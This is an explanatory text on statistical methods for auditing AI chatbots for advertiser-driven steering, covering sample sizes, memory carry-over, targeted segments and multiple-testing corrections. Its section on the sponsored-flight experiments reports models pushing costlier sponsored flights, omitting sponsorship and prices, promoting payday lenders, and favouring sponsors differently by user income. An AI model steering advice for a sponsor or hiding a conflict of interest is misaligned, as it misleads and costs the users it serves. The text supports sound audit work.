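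A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, but at a baseline of 20% it means that the accounts' true rates have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The same number of answers is worth far more when it comes from more accounts:

| Accounts | Answers from each | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 840 |
| 500 | 10 | 3,450 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |

With only 50 accounts, even an endless supply of questions could never be worth more than 50 / 0.05, or 1,000 independent answers.

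The problem is worst when each account belongs to only one arm, as when the auditor switches ads off in 25 accounts and leaves them on in the other 25. Any lasting difference between the two groups then looks like an effect of ads. The auditor can safely analyze the results by calculating one recommendation rate per account and comparing the 25 rates in one arm with the 25 in the other. The sample size is then 50, no matter how many questions the auditor asked.

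Entezami and Endres had models build 800 websites for 20 invented people who differed only in name and age. They found, for instance, that personal websites for older people were more likely to have a photo gallery (p = 0.003). But each combination of age group and gender contained only five people, and the statistical tests treated every website as a separate observation, even though many were built for the same person. The results are therefore good evidence about those 20 people but weaker evidence about older users in general.

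An auditor could lower the correlation by giving all accounts the same invented profile. This would make the test more sensitive, but the result would apply only to users with similar profiles.

### Comparing both arms within each account

A better solution is to use every account in both arms, since Free users who switch ads off can later switch them back on. Pairing by account works like pairing by question. If a user's history adds 9 points to the chain's rate in both settings, those 9 points cancel. The remaining variation comes from sampling noise and from differences in the steering effect between users, since ads might shift one user's answers by 8 points and another's by none.

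The standard error of the average effect is then

SE = √( (S + 2W/k) / m )

where m is the number of accounts, k the number of answers per account in each arm, W the variance of answers within an account, and S the variance of the steering effect from account to account.

With a 20% baseline and a correlation of 0.05, W is 0.95 × 0.16 = 0.152. For 50 accounts and 5,000 answers in total, and leaving aside differences between questions, the designs compare as follows:

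| Design | Standard error | Smallest bias found with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 25 accounts in each arm | 2.8 points | 7.7 points |
| Both arms in each account, same effect on everyone | 1.1 points | 3.1 points |
| Both arms, effect varies by 4 points (standard deviation) | 1.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Both arms, effect varies by 10 points | 1.8 points | 5.0 points |

To detect an average bias of 2 points with 100 answers per account, an auditor would need about 780 accounts if each were assigned to only one arm. If each account were used in both arms and the effect varied by 4 points between accounts, about 150 would be enough. This advantage shrinks as the effect varies more between accounts, which happens when a company steers only users with certain profiles.

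Pairing removes only those differences between users that stay the same in both settings. If the account's memory changes between the first setting and the second, the two rates no longer describe the same user.

### When one trial changes the next

Carry-over is the effect of an earlier trial on a later one. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues noticed it in web search and described it in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), an extended version of their 2013 paper. A Google search for "hawaii" changed the results of the next search, for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters, to include a store in Hawaii, even though the searches came from Boston.

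To find out how long one search affects the next, the researchers searched for "test" in one browser, waited, and then searched for "touring". In a second browser, they searched only for "touring". When the wait was under ten minutes, the two browsers shared an average of seven out of ten results for "touring", because the first also returned pages about Turing tests. The effect was gone after ten minutes, so the researchers waited 11 minutes between searches in their main experiments. Their list of 120 searches took about 22 hours.

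Later auditors adopted this waiting period. *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces* (2020), an audit of Amazon, cites the Google result as the reason for waiting 20 minutes between searches. But Hannák and colleagues found no carry-over on Bing, which suggests that each service needs its own test.

Waiting between batches of questions does little to clear ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI designed to last for years. A pause could even add to that memory by giving the background process time to turn the last batch of hotel questions into a new entry.

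A stored detail can also affect answers to questions it has nothing to do with. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to fall asleep to. An assistant that applies the stored preference recommends fast tracks. In their benchmark, people recognized an irrelevant preference as irrelevant 86% of the time and GPT-5 only 12%, although the models had instructions to judge whether each preference applied. Newer models may do better, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a question about restaurants won't affect later answers about hotels.

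The direction of the error depends on the design. Suppose ads lead an assistant to recommend a hotel chain, and its memory then records that the user is interested in that chain. If each account belongs to one arm, the memory adds to the bias in later trials. The audit then overstates the bias an ordinary user would experience, since few travellers ask about hotels a hundred times in a month. If each account serves in both arms, the memory carries over into the ads-off period and makes the bias look smaller.

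#### Fresh accounts and memory resets

Opening a new account for every trial removes all carry-over through memory, but it is laborious and measures only the advice that newcomers get. It may also prevent ads from appearing. To keep ads away from minors, OpenAI predicts users' ages partly from how long an account has existed and how people use it, and a week-old account that asks only about hotels might not be classified as an adult's.

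To reset an old account, the auditor has to delete both the chats and the memories that came from them, since deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete the memory. Any related files and entries in the memory summary have to be removed too. OpenAI warns that these changes may not take effect immediately, but doesn't say how long they take. If the auditor turns off the use of past chats, OpenAI schedules the information drawn from them for deletion within 30 days.

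Temporary chats never create or update memories, and users can choose whether such a chat draws on existing ones, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Zahn (2026), in *ChatGPT*, found this recent option on a free account in Germany on 29 August. OpenAI shows no ads in temporary chats, so they can't supply the ads-on arm. Using them only for the ads-off arm would be a mistake, because the arms would then differ in more than the ads. Temporary chats are still useful in a pilot, where the auditor can measure how much answers differ between accounts without changing the accounts.

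The simplest option for the audit is probably to turn memory off and use ordinary chats, in which ads can still appear. The auditor could describe an invented user in the custom instructions, which OpenAI treats as separate from memory. This setup would not detect bias that works through memory, so the auditor would also need a second, smaller set of accounts with memory on.

#### Randomized order

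If memory has to stay on, the auditor can randomly choose half of the accounts to start with ads on and half to start with ads off, then switch them. This protects against changes that affect all accounts. Suppose that steering adds 5 points to a 20% baseline and that a model update between the two periods adds another 3. Accounts that start with ads on show a difference of 25 − 23 = 2 points, and the others show 28 − 20 = 8. The average is 5 points, which matches the effect of steering.

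Carry-over doesn't cancel in this way. Suppose there is no update, but a period with ads leaves behind memories that add 2 points to the chain's rate in the following period:

| Order | Ads on | Ads off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads on first | 25% | 22% | 3 points |
| Ads off first | 25% | 20% | 5 points |

The average falls from 5 points to 4, and detecting a 4-point bias takes about 1.6 times as many trials. The auditor can check for carry-over by adding each account's two rates and comparing the totals between groups, which are 47 in the first and 45 in the second. But this compares different accounts, so lasting differences between users add noise and the check has little power. If carry-over seems likely, the auditor can use only the first period, which has no carry-over from the other arm but loses the benefit of pairing.

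Hannák and colleagues used two other precautions that still work for chatbots. They ran the same search from all their accounts at the same moment, so that changes in the search index affected every account equally. Each experiment also included a duplicate of one account, with the same settings and actions. Any difference between the results for these two accounts had to be noise, for example from the company's own experiments on users. In a loyalty audit, the assistant should recommend the chain equally often, apart from chance, to two matching groups of accounts with ads off. If it doesn't, a difference between ads on and ads off is weak evidence that ads affect the recommendations.

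### Test accounts or real users

Test accounts let the auditor control the entire history, repeat questions hundreds of times and switch settings at will, but someone has to invent the users. In *Personalization in Practice*, researchers added a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for films, and GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* to 100% of the supposedly Black users and 6% of the supposedly White ones. Only one of 400 real ChatGPT users, half of them Black, received that recommendation. A test account whose profile announces a trait like this will exaggerate differences between users.

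A panel of real users avoids this problem and provides many more accounts. Hannák and colleagues paid 300 people $2 each to let a script run 80 searches through their browsers, while two fresh accounts ran each search at the same time. On Google, results differed between a real user and a fresh account 11.7 percentage points more often than between the two fresh accounts. On Bing, the gap was 15.8 points. Most of the personalization on Google came from location. In separate tests with invented accounts, only location and being logged in measurably changed the results; age, gender and search history did not.

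Panels cost more when people have to do the work by hand. Akbulut and colleagues paid $20 an hour for sessions that averaged 26 minutes. Including the intake survey and a $4 bonus, five sessions cost roughly $56 per person, or about $55,000 for everyone who finished. Wang and colleagues stopped at 13 prompts because more people gave up when the survey was longer. A short survey can still be informative, since 500 people with ten answers each provide about four times as much information as 50 test accounts with a hundred each. But a comparison with ads on and off needs twice as many answers from each person, and anyone who leaves halfway can't be included in the paired analysis.

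The larger problem is privacy. To understand why two users get different answers, the auditor would want to see their stored memories, which can be very personal. The logs that people shared for *Personalization in Practice* included health histories, illegal drug use and details about friends and children who had not consented. Of the users with stored memories, 21% shared them for free and 44% for an extra 40 cents, so most declined even with payment. A hundred audit questions about hotels may also influence the advice that a participant gets afterwards. Turning memory off during the audit would prevent this, but it would also remove much of the realism that justified the panel.

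As a compromise, an auditor could model test accounts on donated data instead of on stereotypes, with consent and after removing identifying details. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella extracted 12,112 memories from the ChatGPT histories of more than 1,200 volunteers, 766 of whom had at least one memory. Gummadi, Holz and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 users. However, volunteers who hand over their chats may not be typical users.

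Wang and colleagues recommend checking simulated users against field data, which is probably the best use of a limited budget. An auditor could ask a few hundred people ten questions each, then adjust the test accounts until they produce a similar recommendation rate and spread. Matching the spread alone isn't enough, because invented people can vary as much as real ones and still get different recommendations, as the study's Profile users did.

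## Steering aimed at only some users

A company that can tell its users apart could steer only the most profitable ones, or those least likely to notice. An audit that averages over all users can miss this bias, even if it is large for the users it affects.

### How averaging hides targeted steering

Suppose that ads raise a hotel chain's recommendation rate from 20% to 30%, but only for business travellers, who make up 5% of users. The overall rate is then 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 30% = 20.5%, so the 10-point bias raises it by only half a point. With the usual false-alarm rate and power, an auditor who samples from all users needs about 101,400 trials per arm to detect the bias, compared with 291 for one who tests only business travellers.

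The same calculation works for any segment. If s is the segment's share of users and b is the bias within it, the overall difference is s × b. Putting this into the sample-size formula, with p as the baseline rate, gives approximately

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / (s² × b²)

The number of trials therefore grows with the inverse square of the segment's share:

| Share of users with a 10-point bias | Overall bias | Trials per arm |
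|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | 291 |
| 20% | 2 points | 6,507 |
| 10% | 1 point | 25,580 |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 101,400 |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 2.5 million |

If the chain costs $20 more than the hotel it replaces and everyone follows the advice, the business travellers lose an average of $2 per booking. Averaged over all users, the loss is 10 cents.

An auditor who samples the general population can avoid most of the extra trials by recording who is a business traveller and analysing that group separately. Finding 291 business travellers takes about 291 / 0.05 = 5,820 trials per arm, because the number of trials now grows with the inverse of their share of the population instead of the inverse square. Test accounts require even fewer trials, since the auditor can give every account a business traveller's profile.

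The auditor's guess about which users are steered doesn't have to be exact. If only 40% of the test accounts belong to the steered group, the measured bias averages 4 points and the audit needs 1,680 trials per arm. That is almost six times 291 but less than 2% of 101,400.

### Sponsored flights for surgeons and warehouse workers

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering varied with users' income in the original version of the sponsored-flight experiment. They began with seven situations in which a user's interests conflict with those of the company that runs the assistant. These situations draw on US advertising rules and the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which a cooperative speaker is truthful, informative, relevant and clear.

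| Conflict | Main result |
|---|---|
| Two similar flights, and the sponsored one costs far more | 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time |
| The user asks to book an airline that isn't a sponsor | GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored flight in 88% of replies, Grok 4.1 Fast in 100% |
| The assistant describes both flights | Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored one more favourably in about 95% of replies, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never |
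| The user might object to the sponsorship | Models left it out in 65% of replies on average |
| The sponsored product has a flaw, here its price | Models left out the price in 21% of replies on average |
| The assistant can do the task itself, here a maths problem | Every model solved it, but Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a study service in 47% of replies |
| The sponsor's product is harmful, here payday loans | Every model tested recommended the lenders in over 60% of replies, except Claude 4.5 Opus with 0–1% |

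(The rates for favourable descriptions and omissions count only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.)

In the test with two similar flights, Wu and colleagues had the model play a travel assistant on a booking site and instructed it to favour three airlines, picked at random in each trial so that no brand had an advantage. The sponsored flight to Mumbai cost roughly twice as much as the other, as in the later replication by Maier and colleagues. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user.

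A sentence in the prompt gave the user's occupation or circumstances. Higher-status users included a neurosurgeon and a partner in a consulting firm, and lower-status users included a warehouse worker and a single parent. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of the higher-status users and 48.6% of the lower-status ones.

Models differed enormously. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 57 for Gemini 3 Pro and only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus, and three weaker models had small gaps in the other direction. Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight in 37% of trials overall, which looks fairly restrained, but that average combines 65% for higher-status users with 8% for the others. (Those two rates come from the paper's appendix and fit the 57-point gap. The introduction gives 74% and 27%, which don't.)

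Reasoning before answering widened the gap in sponsored rates between higher-status and lower-status users. The rate rose by 17.5 percentage points for higher-status users (95% margin of error ±10.4) and fell by 9.0 points for lower-status users (±10.5), though the decrease could be due to chance.

Models differed in whether they advertised more to richer or poorer users. When the user had already chosen an airline, Gemini 3 Pro brought up the sponsored alternative to 93% of higher-status users and 66% of lower-status ones, while Llama 4 Maverick with reasoning brought it up to 31% of higher-status users and 53% of lower-status ones. An auditor who tested only wealthy profiles, assuming they are worth more to advertisers, would have underestimated Llama's bias.

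Wu and colleagues also varied the commission and varied the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000. They measured cost as the price divided by the user's wealth, so the same price gap counts 500 times as much for the poorest user as for the richest. Most models adjusted their advice to this cost, but fewer responded consistently to the commission's size. Even when the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, models recommended the sponsored flight 21.4% of the time on average.

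Results for a single model may depend on details of the set-up. In the original regression, GPT-3.5 was only weakly sensitive to wealth, but in the replication, wealth had a strong effect on its advice.

The profiles also differed in the reason for travel. The higher-status users were flying to a concert, a holiday or a professional retreat, while the lower-status users were flying because of a problem with a landlord or because a relative needed care. A model may have recommended the cheaper flight because the trip was an emergency. To isolate the effect of income, the auditor would have to give the surgeon and the warehouse worker the same reason to travel.

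### Tailoring and steering

An assistant should adapt its advice to what it knows about each user. A student and an executive who ask for a hotel in Lisbon probably want different hotels, so recommending an expensive chain more often to the executive can be good service. It becomes steering when a commercial interest changes the advice.

Wu and colleagues' results can't separate tailoring from the effect of sponsorship, because the instructions mentioned the sponsors in every trial. Suppose that, without sponsorship, the same models would have recommended the more expensive flight to 20% of higher-status users and 5% of lower-status ones. The sponsorship would then have added about 44 percentage points for both groups, and the whole gap between them would come from tailoring. If the models would never have recommended that flight without sponsorship, the whole gap would come from the sponsorship.

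An auditor therefore needs both arms in both segments:

| Segment | Ads off | Ads on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 35% | 37% | 2 points |
| Students | 10% | 18% | 8 points |

Ads change the assistant's advice to students four times as much as its advice to executives. But with ads on, it still recommends the chain to executives about twice as often as to students, so an auditor who looked only at the results with ads on might conclude that the company targets executives.

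The difference between the two changes, here 6 points, is called an interaction. It is zero if ads affect both segments equally, even if the segments got different advice to begin with. A test of the interaction therefore can't detect steering that affects everyone equally, so the auditor also has to test the average effect.

An interaction can also appear when nobody targeted the segment. Suppose ads raise the chain's score, which the language model converts into a probability, by 0.3 for every user. This multiplies the odds of a recommendation by e^0.3, or 1.35. A rate of 20% in one segment rises to 25.2%, a bias of 5.2 percentage points, while a rate of 5% in another rises to 6.6%, a bias of 1.6 points. Percentage points are the right measure of harm, because users in the first segment do get more biased advice. To judge whether the company singled a group out, the auditor should also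 compare how much the odds changed in each segment.

### Why interactions can need 16 times the sample

In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman imagines a study of half men and half women that has an 80% chance of detecting a treatment's average effect. If the effect differs between men and women by half the average effect, the study has only about a 10% chance of detecting that difference.

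Gelman later laid out the reasoning in a post of almost the same name, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). It starts from the fact that an interaction has twice the standard error of an average effect. In a loyalty audit with N trials in total, the average effect compares two arms of N/2 trials each. If v is the variance of a single answer, the standard error is

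√( v/(N/2) + v/(N/2) ) = 2√(v/N)

The interaction compares four groups of N/4 trials, namely each segment with ads on and with ads off, and the errors of all four add up:

√( 4 × v/(N/4) ) = 4√(v/N)

If an interaction is half as large as the average effect and has twice the standard error, it is a quarter as many standard errors from zero. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so making up that factor of four takes 4² = 16 times as many trials.

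The same numbers give a reason to be suspicious of a significant interaction from a small audit. If a study has 80% power to detect the average effect, the true average effect is 2.8 standard errors, so the interaction is 0.7 standard errors. The measured interaction must reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant, so any significant estimate is at least 2.8 times the true size.

Whether 16 is the right factor for a loyalty audit depends on how the company steers. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions by whether the effect shrinks, disappears or reverses in the second group, because each pattern needs a different sample. With two equally large segments and a 20% baseline, the totals for a loyalty audit are:

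| Bias in each segment | Average bias | Interaction | Trials to detect the average | Trials to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 points | 5 points | 2.5 points | 2,182 | 34,900 |
| 10 and 0 points | 5 points | 10 points | 2,182 | 2,168 |
| 10 and −10 points | 0 points | 20 points | impossible | 488 |

Gelman's factor of 16 applies to the top row, where the company steers everyone but steers some people a little more. If it steers only one of the two segments, the interaction is twice the average bias, and detecting either takes about the same number of trials. If it steers one segment towards the chain and the other away from it, the two biases cancel in the average, but the interaction is easy to detect. The factor of 16 is therefore a good reason not to look for slight differences between segments, but testing for targeted steering is still worthwhile.

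Auditors sometimes try to avoid running more trials by testing each segment separately. Suppose that, with 1,000 trials per arm in each segment, ads raise the chain's rate from 20% to 26% among executives and from 20% to 23% among students. The first rise is statistically significant and the second isn't, but the two effects differ by only 3 points, with a standard error of 2.6 points. Chance could easily produce that difference, so these results don't show that the company steers only executives.

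In Wu and colleagues' experiment, reasoning produced a significant change for higher-status users but not for lower-status ones, which on its own would prove little about whether its effect differed between the groups. The proper test is to compare the two changes, which differ by 26.5 points. If their errors are independent, the 95% margin on that difference is about 15 points, so reasoning very probably did affect the two groups differently.

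### Who sees ads in ChatGPT

Auditors can't test every segment this thoroughly, so it helps to know which users advertisers reach. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost tiers. That analysis comes from *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, the audit by Lurie and colleagues that found ads clearly separated from the answers. The audit appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, according to *Ads for Agents* (2026).

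The researchers based their 91 test accounts on the income and racial make-up of real neighbourhoods. Communicate Online reports that they ran more than 127,000 conversations through the accounts, using 335 prompts, and saw ads from 191 advertisers. The odds of seeing an ad were 2% lower for each additional $1,000 of median household income.

This small effect compounds with each $1,000. Over a difference of $50,000, the factor is 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.36, so an account from the poorer neighbourhood had about 2.7 times the odds of seeing an ad. Ads were rare for everyone, at roughly one for every 35 conversations.

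Lurie and colleagues found no significant relationship between race and ads, but cautioned that their sample was too small to be conclusive. Race and income vary only between accounts, so the sample size for these comparisons is closer to 91 than to the 127,000 conversations collected.

Besides neighbourhood, the price of a user's device can stand in for income. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) used it this way in an audit of TikTok's ads. The paper also gives a reason to pay attention to poorer users, who may have less flexibility to look for better alternatives if they see higher prices.

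The ChatGPT study measured exposure to labelled ads, not steering in the answers, and it can't explain the income gap. Advertisers may have targeted poorer neighbourhoods, or the simulated users may have talked about different things. Still, if advertising did influence answers, the effect would plausibly be strongest where ads appear most often. Lower-income profiles are therefore a sensible early choice for a loyalty audit, even though the models Wu and colleagues tested mostly favoured sponsors more when the user seemed well off.

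### Segments the auditor has not thought of

A company might steer people who have recently divorced, or people who travel with a dog, and the auditor might never think to test them. One defence is to draw user profiles at random from the whole population. The calculation is the same as for the rule of three. If a segment has a share s, the chance that N random profiles all miss it is (1 − s)^N, and setting this to 5% gives

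N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s), or roughly 3/s

A tester needs 59 profiles for a 95% chance of including at least one member of a segment that contains 5% of users. The number rises to 299 for a segment that contains 1% of users and to 2,995 for one that contains 0.1%.

Segments that small are easy to create by combining traits. Ten yes-or-no traits, such as whether the user has children or owns a car, produce 1,024 combinations, each containing about 0.1% of users if all were equally common. Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021), in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, warn that such complexity can make outside auditors miss important errors. To manage it, they had software generate the test material, which let volunteers post 477 ads to check how Facebook and Google enforced their political advertising rules.

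Automation helps less if all the accounts come from a few templates. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* lists constructing representative samples among the difficulties of black-box audits. If an auditor's software creates 1,000 accounts, each with its own random profile, there is a 63% chance that at least one belongs to a segment that makes up 0.1% of users. The chance falls to 2% if the accounts are instead 50 copies of each of 20 random profiles.

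Including one member of the targeted segment in the audit is also seldom enough. With 100 answers per arm from that profile, the auditor would detect a 10-point bias only 37% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes 291 answers per arm, and because the auditor doesn't know which profile matters, all 2,995 profiles need that many. The total is about 1.7 million answers, before correcting for the false alarms that so many tests would produce. A 2-point bias would take 39 million. If the auditor instead averaged over all users, detecting a 10-point bias in 0.1% of them would take even more, about 250 million trials per arm.

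An auditor with a normal budget should therefore state how small a segment the audit could have missed. A random sample of 300 profiles, for example, could easily include no one from a segment that makes up less than 1% of users. If the auditor made up the profiles, the audit can't support such a statement, because the profiles reflect the auditor's idea of a typical user.

Some targeted groups share no trait that an auditor could imitate. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) summarizes tests by the news outlet 404 Media, which found that advertisers can upload lists of contact details and show ads to the matching ChatGPT users. OpenAI requires each list to match at least 25,000 users. Among 100 million users, 25,000 is 0.025%, so a panel would need almost 12,000 randomly chosen people for a 95% chance of including at least one person on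 the list. A new test account with an unused email address would presumably never be on such a list. These lists control labelled ads, and there is no evidence that they affect answers.

The same tool might help auditors. Advertisers can use shorter lists to exclude people from a campaign. An auditor working with a hotel that advertises could therefore upload the addresses of a randomly chosen half of the test accounts, so that the hotel's ads could reach only the other half. If the assistant recommended the hotel more often to that other half, its advice would depend on whom the advertiser was targeting. The comparison would not detect a bias that favours the hotel for every user.

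## Testing many brands, questions and user segments at once

A thorough auditor might compare an assistant's answers with ads on and ads off for 40 brands in each of 10 product categories, and repeat this for 25 user segments. That makes 10,000 tests. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, an unbiased assistant would set off about 500 false alarms.

Any real biases would be hard to distinguish from the false alarms. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 tests involve real steering and the audit detects 80 of those. With a 5% false-positive rate, the other 9,900 tests would add about 495 false alarms, so about 86% of the reported biases would be false.

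### Three corrections for one list of p-values

Suppose an auditor tests ten hotel chains and sorts them by p-value. Six of the p-values are below 0.05. Three standard corrections replace that cut-off with stricter limits:

| Chain | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| B | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 |
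| C | 0.0160 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 |
| D | 0.0190 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 |
| E | 0.0310 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| F | 0.0450 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 |
| G | 0.2100 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0350 |
| H | 0.3800 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.0400 |
| I | 0.6000 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.0450 |
| J | 0.8500 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so with ten tests each p-value has to be at most 0.005, and only chain A passes. If each test has a 0.5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm across all ten is at most 5%, even if the tests are related.

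Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, proposed a method with the same guarantee but looser limits. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Chains A and B pass, and chain C fails. The second limit can be looser because, if chain A's bias is real, only nine tests could still give a false alarm. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call Holm's method "uniformly better" than Bonferroni's. Holm's method never reports fewer biases than Bonferroni's, but Bonferroni's single limit makes it easier to plan sample sizes.

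*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) describes a method that allows some false alarms but limits the false discovery rate, which is their expected share of all the biases reported. Each p-value has a limit equal to its rank, counted from the smallest, times 0.05/10. The auditor starts with the largest p-value and works down until one is within its limit, which happens at chain D. The auditor then reports D and every chain with a smaller p-value, including C, even though C's p-value exceeds its own limit.

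The 5% is an average over many audits, so a single audit can have a higher share of false alarms. If one of these four results is false, the share is 25%. If no chain benefits from steering, every reported bias is a false alarm, and the method keeps the chance of reporting any bias to at most 5%.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests. Tests of rival hotels aren't independent, because an assistant that recommends one hotel often leaves out another. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction works for any dependence, but it divides the limits by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This sum is 2.9 for ten tests and 9.8 for 10,000. In the example, only chain A's result would remain significant.

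The choice of correction method can change an important conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. The trial had made 15 comparisons of side effects and other events, and nine had p-values below 0.05. Bonferroni's method kept three of these as significant, while Benjamini and Hochberg's kept those three and the difference in deaths.

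Language-model evaluators use the same corrections. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, compared the scores of nine models on the MMLU knowledge test and applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs. After this correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, although a calculation from the published scores gives each an uncorrected p-value of 2% to 3%. A loyalty auditor should also correct for every comparison tested, including those that nobody would highlight, because leaving out unsuccessful tests makes the correction too weak.

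### Correction is cheap, but coverage is expensive

Stricter limits require more trials, but the number grows slowly. For a 10-point rise from a 20% baseline, with 80% power and a Bonferroni correction, each test needs the following:

| Number of tests | Trials per arm for each test | Compared with a single test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 291 | 1.0 times |
| 10 | 493 | 1.7 times |
| 100 | 692 | 2.4 times |
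| 1,000 | 888 | 3.1 times |
| 10,000 | 1,082 | 3.7 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1,466 | 5.0 times |

The tails of a bell curve shrink so fast that moving the cut-off from 1.96 to 4.56 standard errors makes false alarms 10,000 times rarer.

If each of the 10,000 tests needs its own answers, the audit requires far more of them, 5.8 million without any correction and 21.6 million with it. At 5 cents an answer, the corrected audit costs about $1.1 million.

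The auditor can score one answer about hotels for all 40 hotel brands, so only the 250 combinations of segment and category need their own trials. This brings the total down to 541,000 answers, or about $27,000. Adding a brand requires few extra answers because it only makes the correction slightly stricter, but adding a segment requires a whole new set.

Controlling the false discovery rate also saves some trials. If 100 of the 10,000 tests involve a real 10-point bias, finding 80% of them takes about 710 trials per arm with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, instead of 1,082.

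### One steered segment among twenty

Suppose an assistant steers one of 20 equally large segments by 10 percentage points and leaves the others alone. An auditor who tests each segment separately, with a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, needs 553 trials per arm in each segment, or 22,120 answers in all. A single test of all users pooled would need about 202,800 answers, because the bias averages only half a percentage point across all users.

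The pooled test does better when steering is widespread. The table shows how many answers each approach needs for an 80% chance of finding at least one real bias, when the assistant steers some of the 20 segments by 10 points each:

| Steered segments | Average bias | Pooled test | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 202,800 | 22,120 |
| 2 | 1 point | 51,160 | 14,760 |
| 4 | 2 points | 13,014 | 9,920 |
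| 5 | 2.5 points | 8,400 | 8,720 |
| 10 | 5 points | 2,182 | 5,840 |
| 20 | 10 points | 582 | 3,800 |

The pooled test needs fewer trials than separate tests when the assistant steers about a quarter or more of the segments. Separate tests always need the full 22,120 trials to have 80% power to detect a particular steered segment, rather than at least one of them.

An auditor who doesn't know how widespread the steering is can run both the pooled test and the separate segment tests on the same answers. They could allow a 2.5% risk of a false alarm for the pooled test and divide another 2.5% among the 20 segments. Each segment then needs 613 trials per arm instead of 553, for a total of 24,520 answers, only 11% more. The pooled test could also detect an average bias of about 1.6 points from those answers.

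### Detecting a bias without locating it

An audit can show that an assistant steers some users without showing which ones. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, retell a story from John Tukey's 1976 class notes. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant results at the 5% level. A senior researcher points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

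Tukey proposed a test of the whole collection, called higher criticism:

score = √N × (share of significant tests − cut-off) / √(cut-off × (1 − cut-off))

N is the number of tests and the cut-off is 0.05. The psychologist's score is −0.4, and Tukey suggested treating a score of 2 or more as evidence that some effects are real. If an audit of 10,000 independent tests found 560 significant results, its score would be 2.8. The auditor would have good evidence of some bias but couldn't tell which of the 560 results were real.

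Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, calculate the score at many cut-offs and take the highest. The auditor sorts the p-values and uses each one in the smaller half as the cut-off in turn. Donoho and Jin recommend skipping any p-value below 1/N, because one p-value that is tiny by chance could otherwise dominate the score. Trying so many cut-offs makes high scores more likely by chance, so with a few thousand tests the highest score has to exceed about 3.2 instead of 2.

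Suppose that 100 of 10,000 tests involve real but weak biases, each with a true size of two standard errors. With a Bonferroni correction, the auditor would have less than a 1% chance of detecting any given bias. But at a cut-off of 0.1%, about 24 tests would be significant instead of the 10 expected by chance, which gives a score of 4.3. Around 14 of those 24 would be real biases, but the auditor could not tell which ones.

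Donoho and Jin proved that, with a very large number of tests, their method detects rare effects whenever any method could. It beats both Bonferroni's method and Benjamini and Hochberg's when the number of real effects is roughly between the fourth root and the square root of the number of tests. For 10,000 tests, that means between 10 and 100 real effects. It has no advantage when effects are rarer than that. These results describe what happens as the number of tests grows very large, so they are only a rough guide to an audit of this size.

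The method also assumes independent tests, which is a problem when one answer supplies data on 40 rival hotels. The auditor can address this by randomly shuffling the arm labels among whole accounts, recalculating the score, and repeating this a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Evidence of steering for any brand, question or user segment would be enough to contradict OpenAI's pledge about ChatGPT's answers. But the auditor has to identify the affected users to warn them or estimate their losses.

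### Segments that overlap

Users belong to many segments at once, and testing one trait at a time can hide how an assistant treats combinations of traits. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a system that accepts only black men and white women. It looks fair by race and by gender because it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but it rejects every black woman and every white man.

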